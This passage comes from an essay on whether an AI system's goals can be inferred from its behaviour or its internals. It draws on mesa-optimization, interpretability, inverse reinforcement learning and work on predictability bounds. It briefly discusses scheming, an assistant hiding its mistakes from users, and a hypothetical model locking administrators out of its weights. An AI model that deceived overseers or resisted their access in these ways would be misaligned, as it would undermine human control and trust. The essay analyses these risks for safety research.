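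Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes based criteria for belief and desire on experiments like these. An animal's action reflects a desire if it changes when the outcome loses its value to the animal, and a belief if it changes when the action no longer causes the outcome. To test for belief, an experimenter might stop rewarding one action and reward another instead, to see whether the animal can learn the difference. Okasha considers the belief criterion too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief without being able to learn what causes what. Okasha also doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioral criteria, because the link between mental representations and behavior is too indirect.

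Dickinson concluded in a 1985 review that an action becomes a habit when the animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses a lever and how much food it gets, not simply because it has had a lot of training. A rat that always presses at the same high rate never finds out what happens when it presses less. Rewards that depend on the passage of time have a similar effect, because pressing faster earns the rat little extra food. Experimenters have tended to find that rats trained with such rewards adjust less to devaluation than rats whose food depends on the number of presses. So the same lever-pressing can be an action or a habit, depending on how the rat learned it.

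Outcome devaluation is strong evidence for the first premise. It is weaker evidence for the second, because Adams and Dickinson did not examine the rats' brains. They observed the rats' behavior in a new condition, and the best predictor of that behavior was the amount and kind of training each rat had received. A realist can say that the two groups behaved differently because a representation of the pellets guided only one group's pressing. A strong instrumentalist can accept the results and say that "wants the pellets" merely summarizes how a rat would respond to such changes.

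The effect of overtraining is also less reliable than the classic result suggests. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they failed to produce it in people. Anyone who used the length of training to predict whether a person was acting from habit could easily be wrong.

Observers can also mistake a simple rule for a plan. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which hunt by making long detours around obstacles. According to Okasha, experiments showed that a spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines in its field of vision. Its behavior looks like planning because it seems to scan the terrain before setting off and keeps going even when it can no longer see its prey. Someone who knew the rule would expect that misleading lines might lead the spider astray, which they would have no reason to expect if they thought it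 was planning.

The best-known story of this kind is about the digger wasp, which drags a paralyzed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and in the popular version she will repeat this for as long as the experimenter likes. Dennett helped make the story famous. The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced it to observations by the nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre and found that the results had always been mixed. Some of Fabre's own wasps soon took the cricket straight in, and endless repetition is not the norm. People had judged the wasp to be more rigid than it was, based on an anecdote that few of them had checked.

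### The objective inside a network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) applied a similar distinction to AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because although people searched for a design that would keep water in the bottle, the cap itself does no searching. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behavior alone.

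By this definition, a training process is an optimizer, because it searches for parameters that earn more reward. It may sometimes produce a network that also carries out a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to score its options the mesa-objective. They contrast this with the network's behavioral objective, which observers infer from what it does.

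Even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioral objective, the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap, but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective.

The distinction helps explain why the second premise might be true. After training ends, the designers' reward no longer influences what the network does, and a mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect its behavior in changed conditions to keep serving the mesa-objective more reliably than the objective the designers rewarded.

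They illustrate this with an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze. All the doors in training are red. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, go to the red objects or do nothing sensible. But an investigator who had discovered that the agent scored its plans by whether they ended at something red could predict that it would go past the blue doors.

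This prediction would still rest on several assumptions. The agent would have to be able to find its way around the new maze, and the part that detects red would have to work there as it did in training. The agent learned that part in training, so it might respond to orange objects or fail in dim light. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that an agent which searches will have a coherent objective. They call this reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

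We also don't know how often networks contain anything that fits the definition. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* counts an agent as goal-directed in the mechanistic sense roughly when we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues that goal. It conjectures that agents which behave as if they have goals will also be goal-directed in this sense, at least if their goals are complicated enough and their environments diverse enough. This would help the realist, because there would usually be a separate goal to find. The conjecture would be false if a large collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in many different environments, and the essay leaves open whether one could.

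### Reading beliefs and desires from a network

Even if a network contains a goal, investigators have to translate millions of numbers into a statement such as "it wants the coin". The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a research program for doing this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that to understand an AI system we need to know its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending something to be the case, and that finding out which concepts it uses is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or a rule against it. Similarly, a system that represents a war might believe that the war has started or have the war as a goal.

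Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, a second program that would use the facts about an AI system's algorithm and internal states to produce a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. A log for the coin agent could show whether it had the goal of touching the coin.

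The proposal develops an older debate about how to interpret a person from scratch. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behavior alone. In a reply to Davidson, David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the person. Chalmers sides with Lewis and reports that approaches restricted to behavior, including Dennett's, have gradually lost favor. Lewis did not regard this kind of interpretation as a real-life task, because nobody has complete knowledge of a person's brain. Researchers can come much closer with an artificial network, because they can record all its parameters and activations and run it again under different conditions.

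Researchers would still need principles that connect these facts to beliefs and desires. Chalmers describes two that many theories share. The first is that an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that becomes active whenever a coin is on the screen may represent coins. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. If strengthening that unit makes the agent go toward coins, this is further evidence that it represents them. Theorists widely believe that neither principle is sufficient alone, and Chalmers says there is no complete theory yet.

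Goals are particularly hard to detect with a probe, a small classifier that researchers often train on a network's activations to read information from it. To train a probe that tells whether a certain square in a board game holds a black piece, for example, researchers must already know the right answer for each training position. A probe for goals would require examples of systems whose goals they already knew, and these are hard to find when goals are what they are trying to discover. Chalmers says that probing works for states like belief but does not obviously extend to goals.

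Other methods leave a similar gap. Researchers at Anthropic separated the activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features and found one that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this feature might reflect an explicit goal of being sycophantic. But people can flatter others without the concept of flattery, so the feature might only indicate a tendency in the model's behavior. The difference matters for prediction because a model with the goal might look for new ways to flatter users in unfamiliar situations, whereas a tendency might disappear.

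If researchers found a goal inside a system and could change what the system pursued by altering that goal, they would be treating it as a cause of behavior. This is the main reason to accept the third premise, that relying on internal evidence means treating goals as real internal states. However, Chalmers concedes that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behavior better than a list of its attitudes. He values attitudes partly because people can understand them and because they give reasons for actions and capture generalizations that an algorithmic description would miss. An instrumentalist could therefore regard talk of a network's goals as a convenient summary of how its algorithm works.

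## The case that neither behavior nor internals fixes a goal

The realist's argument assumes that a system has a particular goal to find, which Rajcic and Søgaard doubt. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behavior or from internals, because a measurement only shows how well some formal model fits the system. If they are right, the two observers of the coin agent may be arguing over a question that has no answer, and looking inside the network won't supply one.

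### A maze without cheese

The behavioral definition that Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize is maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores a mouse by how well the pursuit of cheese predicts its moves. If someone takes the cheese out of the maze, no route is better than any other for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to pursue it as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive unless it is qualified, because any agent would count as pursuing anything it cannot influence.

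However, MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that such goals score zero. If moving left and moving right have the same expected utility c, the formula for the cheese-seeking policy becomes:

q(left | s) = exp(β · c) / (exp(β · c) + exp(β · c)) = 1/2

This holds for every value of β, so the policy predicts no better than guessing, and the score is log(1/2) − log(1/2) = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard mention this proof in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behavior could get in the empty maze. A mouse that searches every corner and a mouse that falls asleep would both score 0, and so would count as equally goal-directed toward cheese.

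The reply identifies a real blind spot, but a maze where the only possible score is 0 provides no evidence. A strong instrumentalist would ask what each mouse would do if someone put the cheese back.

Philosophers have found it hard to define goals by what a system would do in various circumstances. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We might say the cat is trying to catch a mouse because it would chase one that came out. But it would also go to a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't crouching there to get cream. Tugby adds a case in which the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse came out. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it had been crouching there to catch one. We could add "unless something interferes" to the definition, but we would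 have to say what counts as interference without just meaning whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse. Tugby therefore suggests taking seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that explains, and doesn't merely summarize, what a system would do.

These cases are less of a problem for someone who only wants to predict what the cat will do. Knowing that it would chase a mouse, drink cream and prefer salmon to a mouse is useful even if it doesn't settle why the cat is crouching.

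Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away, it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious obstacle to measuring goals in realistic settings, but as they acknowledge, failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

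### This cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger

Even if the cheese is there and the mouse always runs to it, we can describe the mouse's goal in many ways. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or to claim it and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how, in general, we can distinguish a system that aims at a situation meeting certain conditions from one that aims at meeting those conditions and one more. A tennis player, for example, may be trying to win or trying to win within an hour.

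Experiments could answer many of these questions. We could replace the cheese with another piece, or offer the mouse bread, which should work just as well if the mouse only wants to relieve its hunger. As long as two possible goals would lead to different behavior in some situation, there is a difference to test for. But nobody can run every such experiment, because someone can always add another condition. Some questions may also have no answer. If a mouse sometimes ate cream cheese and sometimes left it, for no consistent reason, there might be no fact about whether its goal included cream cheese.

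### Looking inside for a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a mechanistic approach is the work of Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Xu and Rivera reasoned that an agent has to look further ahead if rewards are sparse, meaning that only a few situations earn any. They imagined generating policies by choosing a reward function at random and finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. They then compared two versions of this procedure, one using sparse rewards and one using rewards of any kind. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions:

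G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | any rewards)

If both versions are equally likely to have been used, this equals p / (1 − p) by Bayes' rule, where p is the probability that π came from the version with sparse rewards. A classifier can learn to estimate p.

To try a similar idea on language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on math problems. Some copies were trained on their predictions of every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, while others were trained sparsely, on their prediction of one randomly chosen token per text. They then trained a classifier on the copies' internal activations and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems. The classifier gave the one-token models the highest probability of sparse training and the all-token models the lowest. Models trained on ten tokens per text fell in between.

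This classifier distinguishes kinds of training rather than goals. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could give the same score to two agents trained on equally sparse rewards, one that learned to reach the coin and one that learned to avoid it. It is also unclear why learning from one token in a text should require more foresight than learning from all of them. Xu and Rivera say their definition fits the intentional stance and is agnostic about an agent's internal structure, so their work is a poor test of realism.

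Rajcic and Søgaard have better general objections. Different mechanisms could produce the same pursuit of cheese, even within one system, so a probe that detects one of them may miss the others. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse that has learned to find cheese by searching for something yellow may be directed toward cheese although nothing inside it represents cheese as such. But, as in the example of the red doors, an investigator who found the detector for yellow could predict that a yellow block would attract the mouse.

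Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that required sorting points into two groups. They then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights, the parameters it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

The result does not support such a broad conclusion. The probes used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations, which show how a network responds to particular inputs. Networks with very different weights can respond in the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to their choice of probe, although neither of the two kinds they tried worked.

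It is also doubtful that these networks had goals. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that an image classifier has the function of labeling pictures but no goal. Its outputs don't affect which picture comes next, so it never learns to produce an output for the sake of a later result. The same is true of a network that sorts points.

Probes have had more success with an agent that moves around. Arghal and colleagues studied a language model navigating to a goal square in a grid. They decoded a rough map from its activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and its actions were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned, its activations came to carry less information about the map and more about its next move. This is evidence that a network can contain readable information about a target. It doesn't show that the target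 is the agent's goal, because an agent whose goal was to go right could also represent the coin's position.

### Flies, pellets and foreign coins

Even complete knowledge of a network's activity might not settle what that activity represents. Philosophers have debated this problem using the example of a frog that shoots out its tongue at passing flies and pellets. The frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet if the visual state that triggers its tongue means "fly", but not if that state means "small dark moving thing".

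On the simplest theory of meaning, a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates a problem with this theory using the example of someone who mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. Because paper caused the thought, the theory implies that the person's concept of a cat means "cat or crumpled paper", and so the person was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory turns mistakes into correct uses of an "either-or" concept.

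Teleosemantics holds that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to deal with. This is meant to explain how a state can misrepresent, since things can fail to perform their functions. Fodor replied that it does not settle what the frog represents, because if flies and small dark moving things always coincided in its habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The coin agent's training raises the same problem, because going to the coin and going to the far right always earned the same reward.

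Dennett made a similar point about changed surroundings with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine in an internal state that indicates a quarter. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, coins that put it in the same state. In Panama, that state indicates a quarter-balboa and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett concluded that what the state means depends on the machine's function in its surroundings, and that no deeper fact about its insides could settle the meaning. But anyone who knows which pieces of metal the machine accepts can predict what it will do in either country.

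Defenders of teleosemantics answer Fodor by looking at what caused a trait to be selected. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. In the frog's case, two causes mattered. The frog caught its prey by responding to something small, dark and moving, and it survived because the prey was nutritious. Ruth Millikan concludes that the state means "frog food", because snapping helped frogs only when food was there. Karen Neander concludes that it means roughly "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's eyes cannot detect nutrients, so evolution cannot have selected them to do so.

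An imaginary case from the philosopher Paul Pietroski shows what depends on this choice. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Those kimu climb a hill each morning to look at red things, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's new state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. On Neander's theory, it represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it.

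To predict the kimu, then, we need to know what its internal state responds to, rather than what made that state useful. The same applies to the coin agent. Someone might argue, following Millikan, that its goal is to reach the coin because touching the coin earned it reward. This might be a reasonable account of what the agent is supposed to do, and would make running past the coin an error, but it would not help anyone predict that error.

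Butlin applies a function-based view to machine learning and says that a system needs a suitable history of learning to have goals. Suppose engineers trained a second network to copy every move of an agent that had learned by reinforcement. Butlin holds that the copy would not be an agent, even if the two behaved identically. As with Shimi's two systems, this difference would not affect prediction if the copy also made the same moves in new conditions.

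Others accept that some representations have no single meaning. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that the frog's state may have several contents at once. "Speck" better captures what the state indicates, while "insect" better explains why snapping makes sense. Bergman stresses that indeterminacy "need not mean that anything goes", since a theory can still rule out most possible contents.

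These two contents largely coincide in the frog's normal surroundings, where specks are usually insects, but less so elsewhere. Bergman discusses a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. Several rules for interpreting the frog's state would give the same answer in every case where its ancestors succeeded but different answers in this one, so we cannot use past success to choose between them.

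### Many tendencies and no single goal

A trained system might also have no single goal, only many tendencies that different situations trigger. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a system's goal-directedness clean if we can separate its goal from the abilities it uses to pursue that goal, so that changing the goal would redirect the same abilities toward something else. He calls it messy if it emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in certain situations, with no clear line between goals, beliefs and skills.

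Carlsmith thinks this is a spectrum and humans are probably somewhere in the middle. We can often work out how to do a task we have never done before. But we also walk past a jar of cookies and take one without having decided to, and a trader's instincts about the bond market may fail in cryptocurrency. Explicit reasoning about how to achieve a goal is more useful when a system must adapt to many environments, while local heuristics are more useful when it must act quickly in a narrow range of them. Carlsmith therefore expects that even somewhat superhuman AI systems may remain messy to some extent.

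Suppose the coin agent tends to approach any coin within three squares and to run right otherwise. These two tendencies would take it to the coin in every training level. If the coin were on a ledge instead, the agent would turn aside for a low ledge and run past a high one. Neither "it wants the coin" nor "it wants to go right" would predict both results. An investigator looking for a single goal might find the coin detector, confirm that it influenced the agent's moves, and wrongly predict that the agent would always turn aside. Some real networks contain parts that favor different goals. Their internals could still help us predict their behavior, but the most useful description might be a list of triggers and responses.

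Carlsmith also describes a skeptic who calls a model goal-directed but means only that it reliably earns reward in training. "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution," the skeptic says, and makes no predictions about what the model will do outside that distribution. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release the model.

Researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training as part of a long-term plan to gain power. Carlsmith suggests that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than being generally helpful does. The system would have to behave well because it calculated that doing so served the plan, and be ready to stop when it no longer did. A messy system might be less capable of scheming, but it would not necessarily be safe, since humans are messy too and many of them seek power.

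### Which distinctions safety needs

Some questions about a system's goals may have no answer, but others can still have clear ones. No exact height separates tall people from everyone else, yet someone over two meters is clearly tall. There may be no fact about whether the coin agent wants to touch the coin or only to be where the coin is. But if it changed direction to reach the coin wherever it was placed, it would still be wrong to say that the agent wants to go right.

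It can be hard to tell in advance which distinctions between goals matter. An AI assistant might aim to do what its user wants, or to do what the user will approve of after checking the result. These goals sound almost the same, and they lead to the same behavior whenever the user can check everything. When the user can't, the second goal may lead the assistant to hide its mistakes. Developers need to distinguish between possible goals only if they would lead to different actions in a situation the system could meet, and one of those actions would cause serious harm.

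Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying the safety of AI agents by observing them in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. But they note the objection that useful simulations would have to anticipate how people will use the agents.

One of their own examples suggests how much precision is enough. They imagine a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights, perhaps to protect the weights, to keep running or to finish a task without interruption. If each of these goals would lead it to lock the administrators out, the administrators can predict the danger and restrict its permissions without knowing which goal it has. They would need to know more before relying on giving it extra time, which would help only if it was trying to finish the task.

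## How much behavior reveals about what a system will do next

The realist's first premise is that goal attributions that fit a system's past behavior equally well can lead to different predictions about what it will do in new conditions. The coin agent illustrates this, but it is an invented case with two convenient candidate goals. Researchers have also worked out mathematically which goals and beliefs are compatible with a given record of behavior, and how differently the system could act next depending on which of them it has. The premise is true in general, but how much the predictions differ depends on how varied the record is and how capable the system is.

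### Inferring a reward from behavior

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent, assumes it is acting optimally for some reward function, and tries to infer that function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and noted that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behavior in a single environment.

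Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an agent's behavior may not reveal its reward function. Representational unidentifiability arises because different reward functions can describe the same preferences. An agent that receives rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four situations will always act like one that receives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent that receives the same reward everywhere is a special case. It has no reason to prefer any action, so any behavior we observe is consistent with it. Rescaled reward functions produce the same behavior in every possible environment, so Amin and Singh regard them as the same incentives in different units. A strong instrumentalist would likewise say that goals that produce the same behavior in every possible environment are the same goal.

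Experimental unidentifiability arises because the observer has not seen the agent in enough environments. Suppose an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, also carries a smaller reward, and the agent passes through y whenever doing so does not lengthen its route to x. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in this maze. An experimenter who moves the walls can discover that y is rewarding too. In another layout, the agent may choose y over x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

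To find out how much such experiments could reveal, Amin and Singh imagined an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. This experimenter can identify the agent's reward function as follows:

1. Put the possible situations in pairs and let the agent choose, within each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other situation. Discard the situations it likes less and repeat until only the best remains.
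2. Find the worst situation in the same way.
3. For every other situation, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble, which leads to the worst situation with probability α and otherwise to the best. Raise or lower α until the agent is indifferent.

If the worst situation has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, any situation the agent values equally with the gamble has reward 1 − α. The experimenter can offer many of these choices at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the allowed error. With 100 situations and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments would be enough.

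In principle, an observer could identify an agent's goal completely without looking inside it, but only if the agent acted optimally and the observer could see what it would do in every situation. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that anyone could have the control over an environment that this would require. They simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 single mazes, and even with the best of them, the largest error in the estimated rewards averaged more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes, each intended to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, reduced the error effectively.

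An AI developer is restricted in a similar way to this experimenter, because some environments are too dangerous to try. If two goals would lead to different behavior only in such an environment, the developer can't distinguish them by observing behavior.

### When the agent may be making mistakes

People often fail to get what they want, so an observer can't always assume that they act optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what behavior reveals without that assumption. The paper models an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

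They proved that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is very short, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. If an agent has collected the coin in every level, for example, all of these descriptions fit:

- It wants coins and plans well.
- It wants to avoid coins but plans perversely, always doing what a good planner with the opposite goal would do.
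- It wants nothing and just follows this policy.
- It wants to make whatever move it makes in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

We would normally use Occam's razor and choose the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The good planner that wants coins and the perverse planner that wants to avoid them differ by only two minus signs, so their programs are almost the same length. The last two descriptions are about as simple as any can be, because a short program can construct them directly from the policy.

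A sensible description of a human is probably more complicated, because it has to specify that person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To infer from a bid how much someone values chocolate, we would need to know how much the digits had distorted the bid. Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument for this part of their conclusion. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. Dennett makes an assumption of this kind when he treats a system as a rational agent.

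More observations would not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the agent's entire policy. But anyone who knows the entire policy can already predict everything the agent will do, so the result is less important for prediction. The competing descriptions disagree about other things, such as what would benefit the agent and what it would do if its planning improved. An agent that wanted coins would keep collecting them, whereas one that had been collecting them through bad planning would start to avoid them. Developers sometimes give a system more time or better tools for planning, and its earlier behavior may then be a poor guide to what it will do.

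### The same goal with different beliefs

Observers can know exactly what the medical AI in Bellot and colleagues' paper is trying to achieve and still be unable to predict its decision. Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI always chooses the option with the best expected outcome according to its world model, which represents how its actions affect its surroundings. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its world model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment.

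The AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery and has two levels, which we can call 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. They respond to the treatments like this:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
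| 1 | 1 | no recovery | recovery |
| 2 | 0 | no recovery | recovery |
| 3 | 0 | recovery | no recovery |
| 4 | 1 | recovery | recovery |
| 5 | 0 | no recovery | no recovery |

Treatment 1 works for three types in five and treatment 0 for two, so the AI learns to prefer treatment 1.

Now suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The AI knows about the drug, but in training it never saw patients of types 2, 3 and 5 with that blood pressure. Its decision will depend on what its world model predicts for them. Bellot and colleagues constructed two models, here called A and B, that both reproduce the first table exactly but make different predictions about patients who take the second drug:

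| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no recovery | recovery | no recovery | recovery |
| 2 | no recovery | no recovery | recovery | no recovery |
| 3 | no recovery | recovery | recovery | no recovery |
| 4 | recovery | recovery | recovery | recovery |
| 5 | no recovery | recovery | recovery | no recovery |
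| Share who recover | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model A will choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. The two AIs have the same goal, would have behaved identically in training, and would have had accurate beliefs about the patients they treated. So observers who correctly attribute that goal to an AI still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

Beliefs matter for the coin agent too. If it wanted the coin but its world model predicted that ledges collapse, it would run past the coin on the ledge, just as it would if it only wanted to go right. The example supports the first premise and makes the second harder to satisfy. Even if the medical AI's network contained an unmistakable representation of the goal that patients recover, an investigator who found it would still have to find out what the AI expected the second drug to do.

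### How far the data narrow the prediction

The record limits how strongly the AI could prefer either treatment, but it doesn't determine which one the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap, Δ, as the difference between the expected outcomes of two decisions according to the AI's own model. Here, Δ is the share of patients who would recover with treatment 1 minus the share who would recover with treatment 0, if all of them took the second drug. The AI will choose treatment 1 if Δ is positive and treatment 0 if it is negative.

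For patients of types 1 and 4, the second drug changes nothing, because their blood pressure is already 1. They make up 0.4 of all patients. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 only for type 4, so these patients contribute 0.4 to the recovery rate for treatment 1 and 0.2 to the rate for treatment 0. The record contains no information about how the remaining 0.6 would respond. In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that treatment 1 would fail for all of them and treatment 0 would work for all of them:

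Δ ≥ 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

In the worst case for treatment 0, the AI believes the reverse:

−Δ ≥ 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

The gap lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, it could have been anywhere between −1 and 1. Model A gives a gap of 0.6, and model B gives −0.4, the lowest value consistent with the data.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if observers can rule out the dangerous decision. The medical AI has only two treatments to choose from, so the two definitions are equivalent in its case, and it is not predictable in either sense.

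Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention sets some variable Z to a value z. If the AI has no other information about the individual case, observers can rule out a decision d* if and only if some alternative d satisfies:

P(Y = 1, Z = z | d) − P(Y = 1, Z = z | d*) − P(Z ≠ z | d*) > 0

Here Y = 1 means the patient recovers, and all the probabilities come from the training environment. The first two terms compare how often each decision was followed by recovery in patients who already had the new value of Z. The last term is the share of patients who did not have it. The alternative's observed advantage must exceed this unobserved share. For the medical AI, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2, but the unobserved share is 0.6, so the condition fails. Whenever it fails, one can construct two world models that fit the data but lead to different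 decisions, as models A and B do.

Suppose instead that 90% of the patients in training already had a blood pressure of 1. If 70% of all patients had this blood pressure and recovered with treatment 1, and only 40% did with treatment 0, the bound would be 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2, and observers could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. The rarer the new condition was in training, the closer the bound falls to −1, where it rules out nothing. The theorem therefore shows that the first premise has little practical consequence in a slightly unusual population, where observers can disagree only a little about what an AI will do, but that they can disagree completely about a condition that almost never occurred in training.

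Data from other environments can narrow the bounds. Suppose the hospital will change both blood pressure and diet, and only 20% of patients in the original data happen to have the new values of both. Suppose also that in a trial where everyone followed the new diet, 40% of participants had the new blood pressure. The unobserved share is then 60% in the trial, compared with 80% in the original data. The second theorem combines such data sets by taking the most informative bound for each decision, provided the AI's world model is accurate in all these environments.

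These calculations assume that observers know what will change. The third theorem concerns an AI that knows some part of its environment will work differently, but nobody has specified how. The gap between any two decisions can then be as low as −1, so observers can't rule out any decision, however much training data they have. A little information about the new environment can help. In one example, the AI moves to an older population, where the share of patients with a blood pressure of 1 is 90% instead of 40%, but nobody knows what else about blood pressure has changed. If the AI learns this percentage, the lower bound for treatment 1 over treatment 0 rises from −1 to −0.55, while the bound in the other direction stays at −1.

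So far the observers have known the AI's goal. If the AI pursues a proxy goal instead, there is more uncertainty. Suppose the AI has its own concept of health, Y*, and that when a patient has recovered by the official measure, Y* also counts the patient as healthy with a probability of at least α. Bellot and colleagues derive these bounds for an environment in which everyone takes the second drug:

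gap for treatment 1 over 0 ≥ α · 0.4 − 1

gap for treatment 0 over 1 ≥ α · 0.2 − 1

With α = 0.9, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the observers knew the goal. If α is 0, the observers know nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, and both bounds are −1. An observer who makes no assumption about the AI's goal therefore learns nothing from this record about what the AI will choose.

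Some of an AI's attitudes would remain hidden even if observers knew its goal and watched it indefinitely. Under one common definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the outcome would have been just as good had the patient belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. Bellot and colleagues proved that any behavior is compatible with an AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so nobody could conclude from behavior alone that an AI intended to be unfair.

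These bounds are worst-case results because they allow for every world model that fits the data, including ones that no training process would be likely to produce. Model B, for example, assumes that treatment 0 cures every patient about whom there is no evidence, which most doctors would not accept without a reason. Observers who know something about how the world works, or about what networks tend to learn, can predict more than the bounds allow. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if observers can assume that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause once some third variable is known. The bounds loosen if the AI's beliefs about the training environment are only approximately right. Allowing those beliefs to differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 lowers the two bounds from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.

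### What competence reveals about a world model

Observers can learn much more about an AI's beliefs if it performs well in many different conditions. Suppose model A is correct. An AI with model B would give treatment 0 to patients taking the second drug, and only 20% of them would recover, although 80% could have. If we knew that the AI also made good decisions for these patients, we could conclude that it does not have model B.

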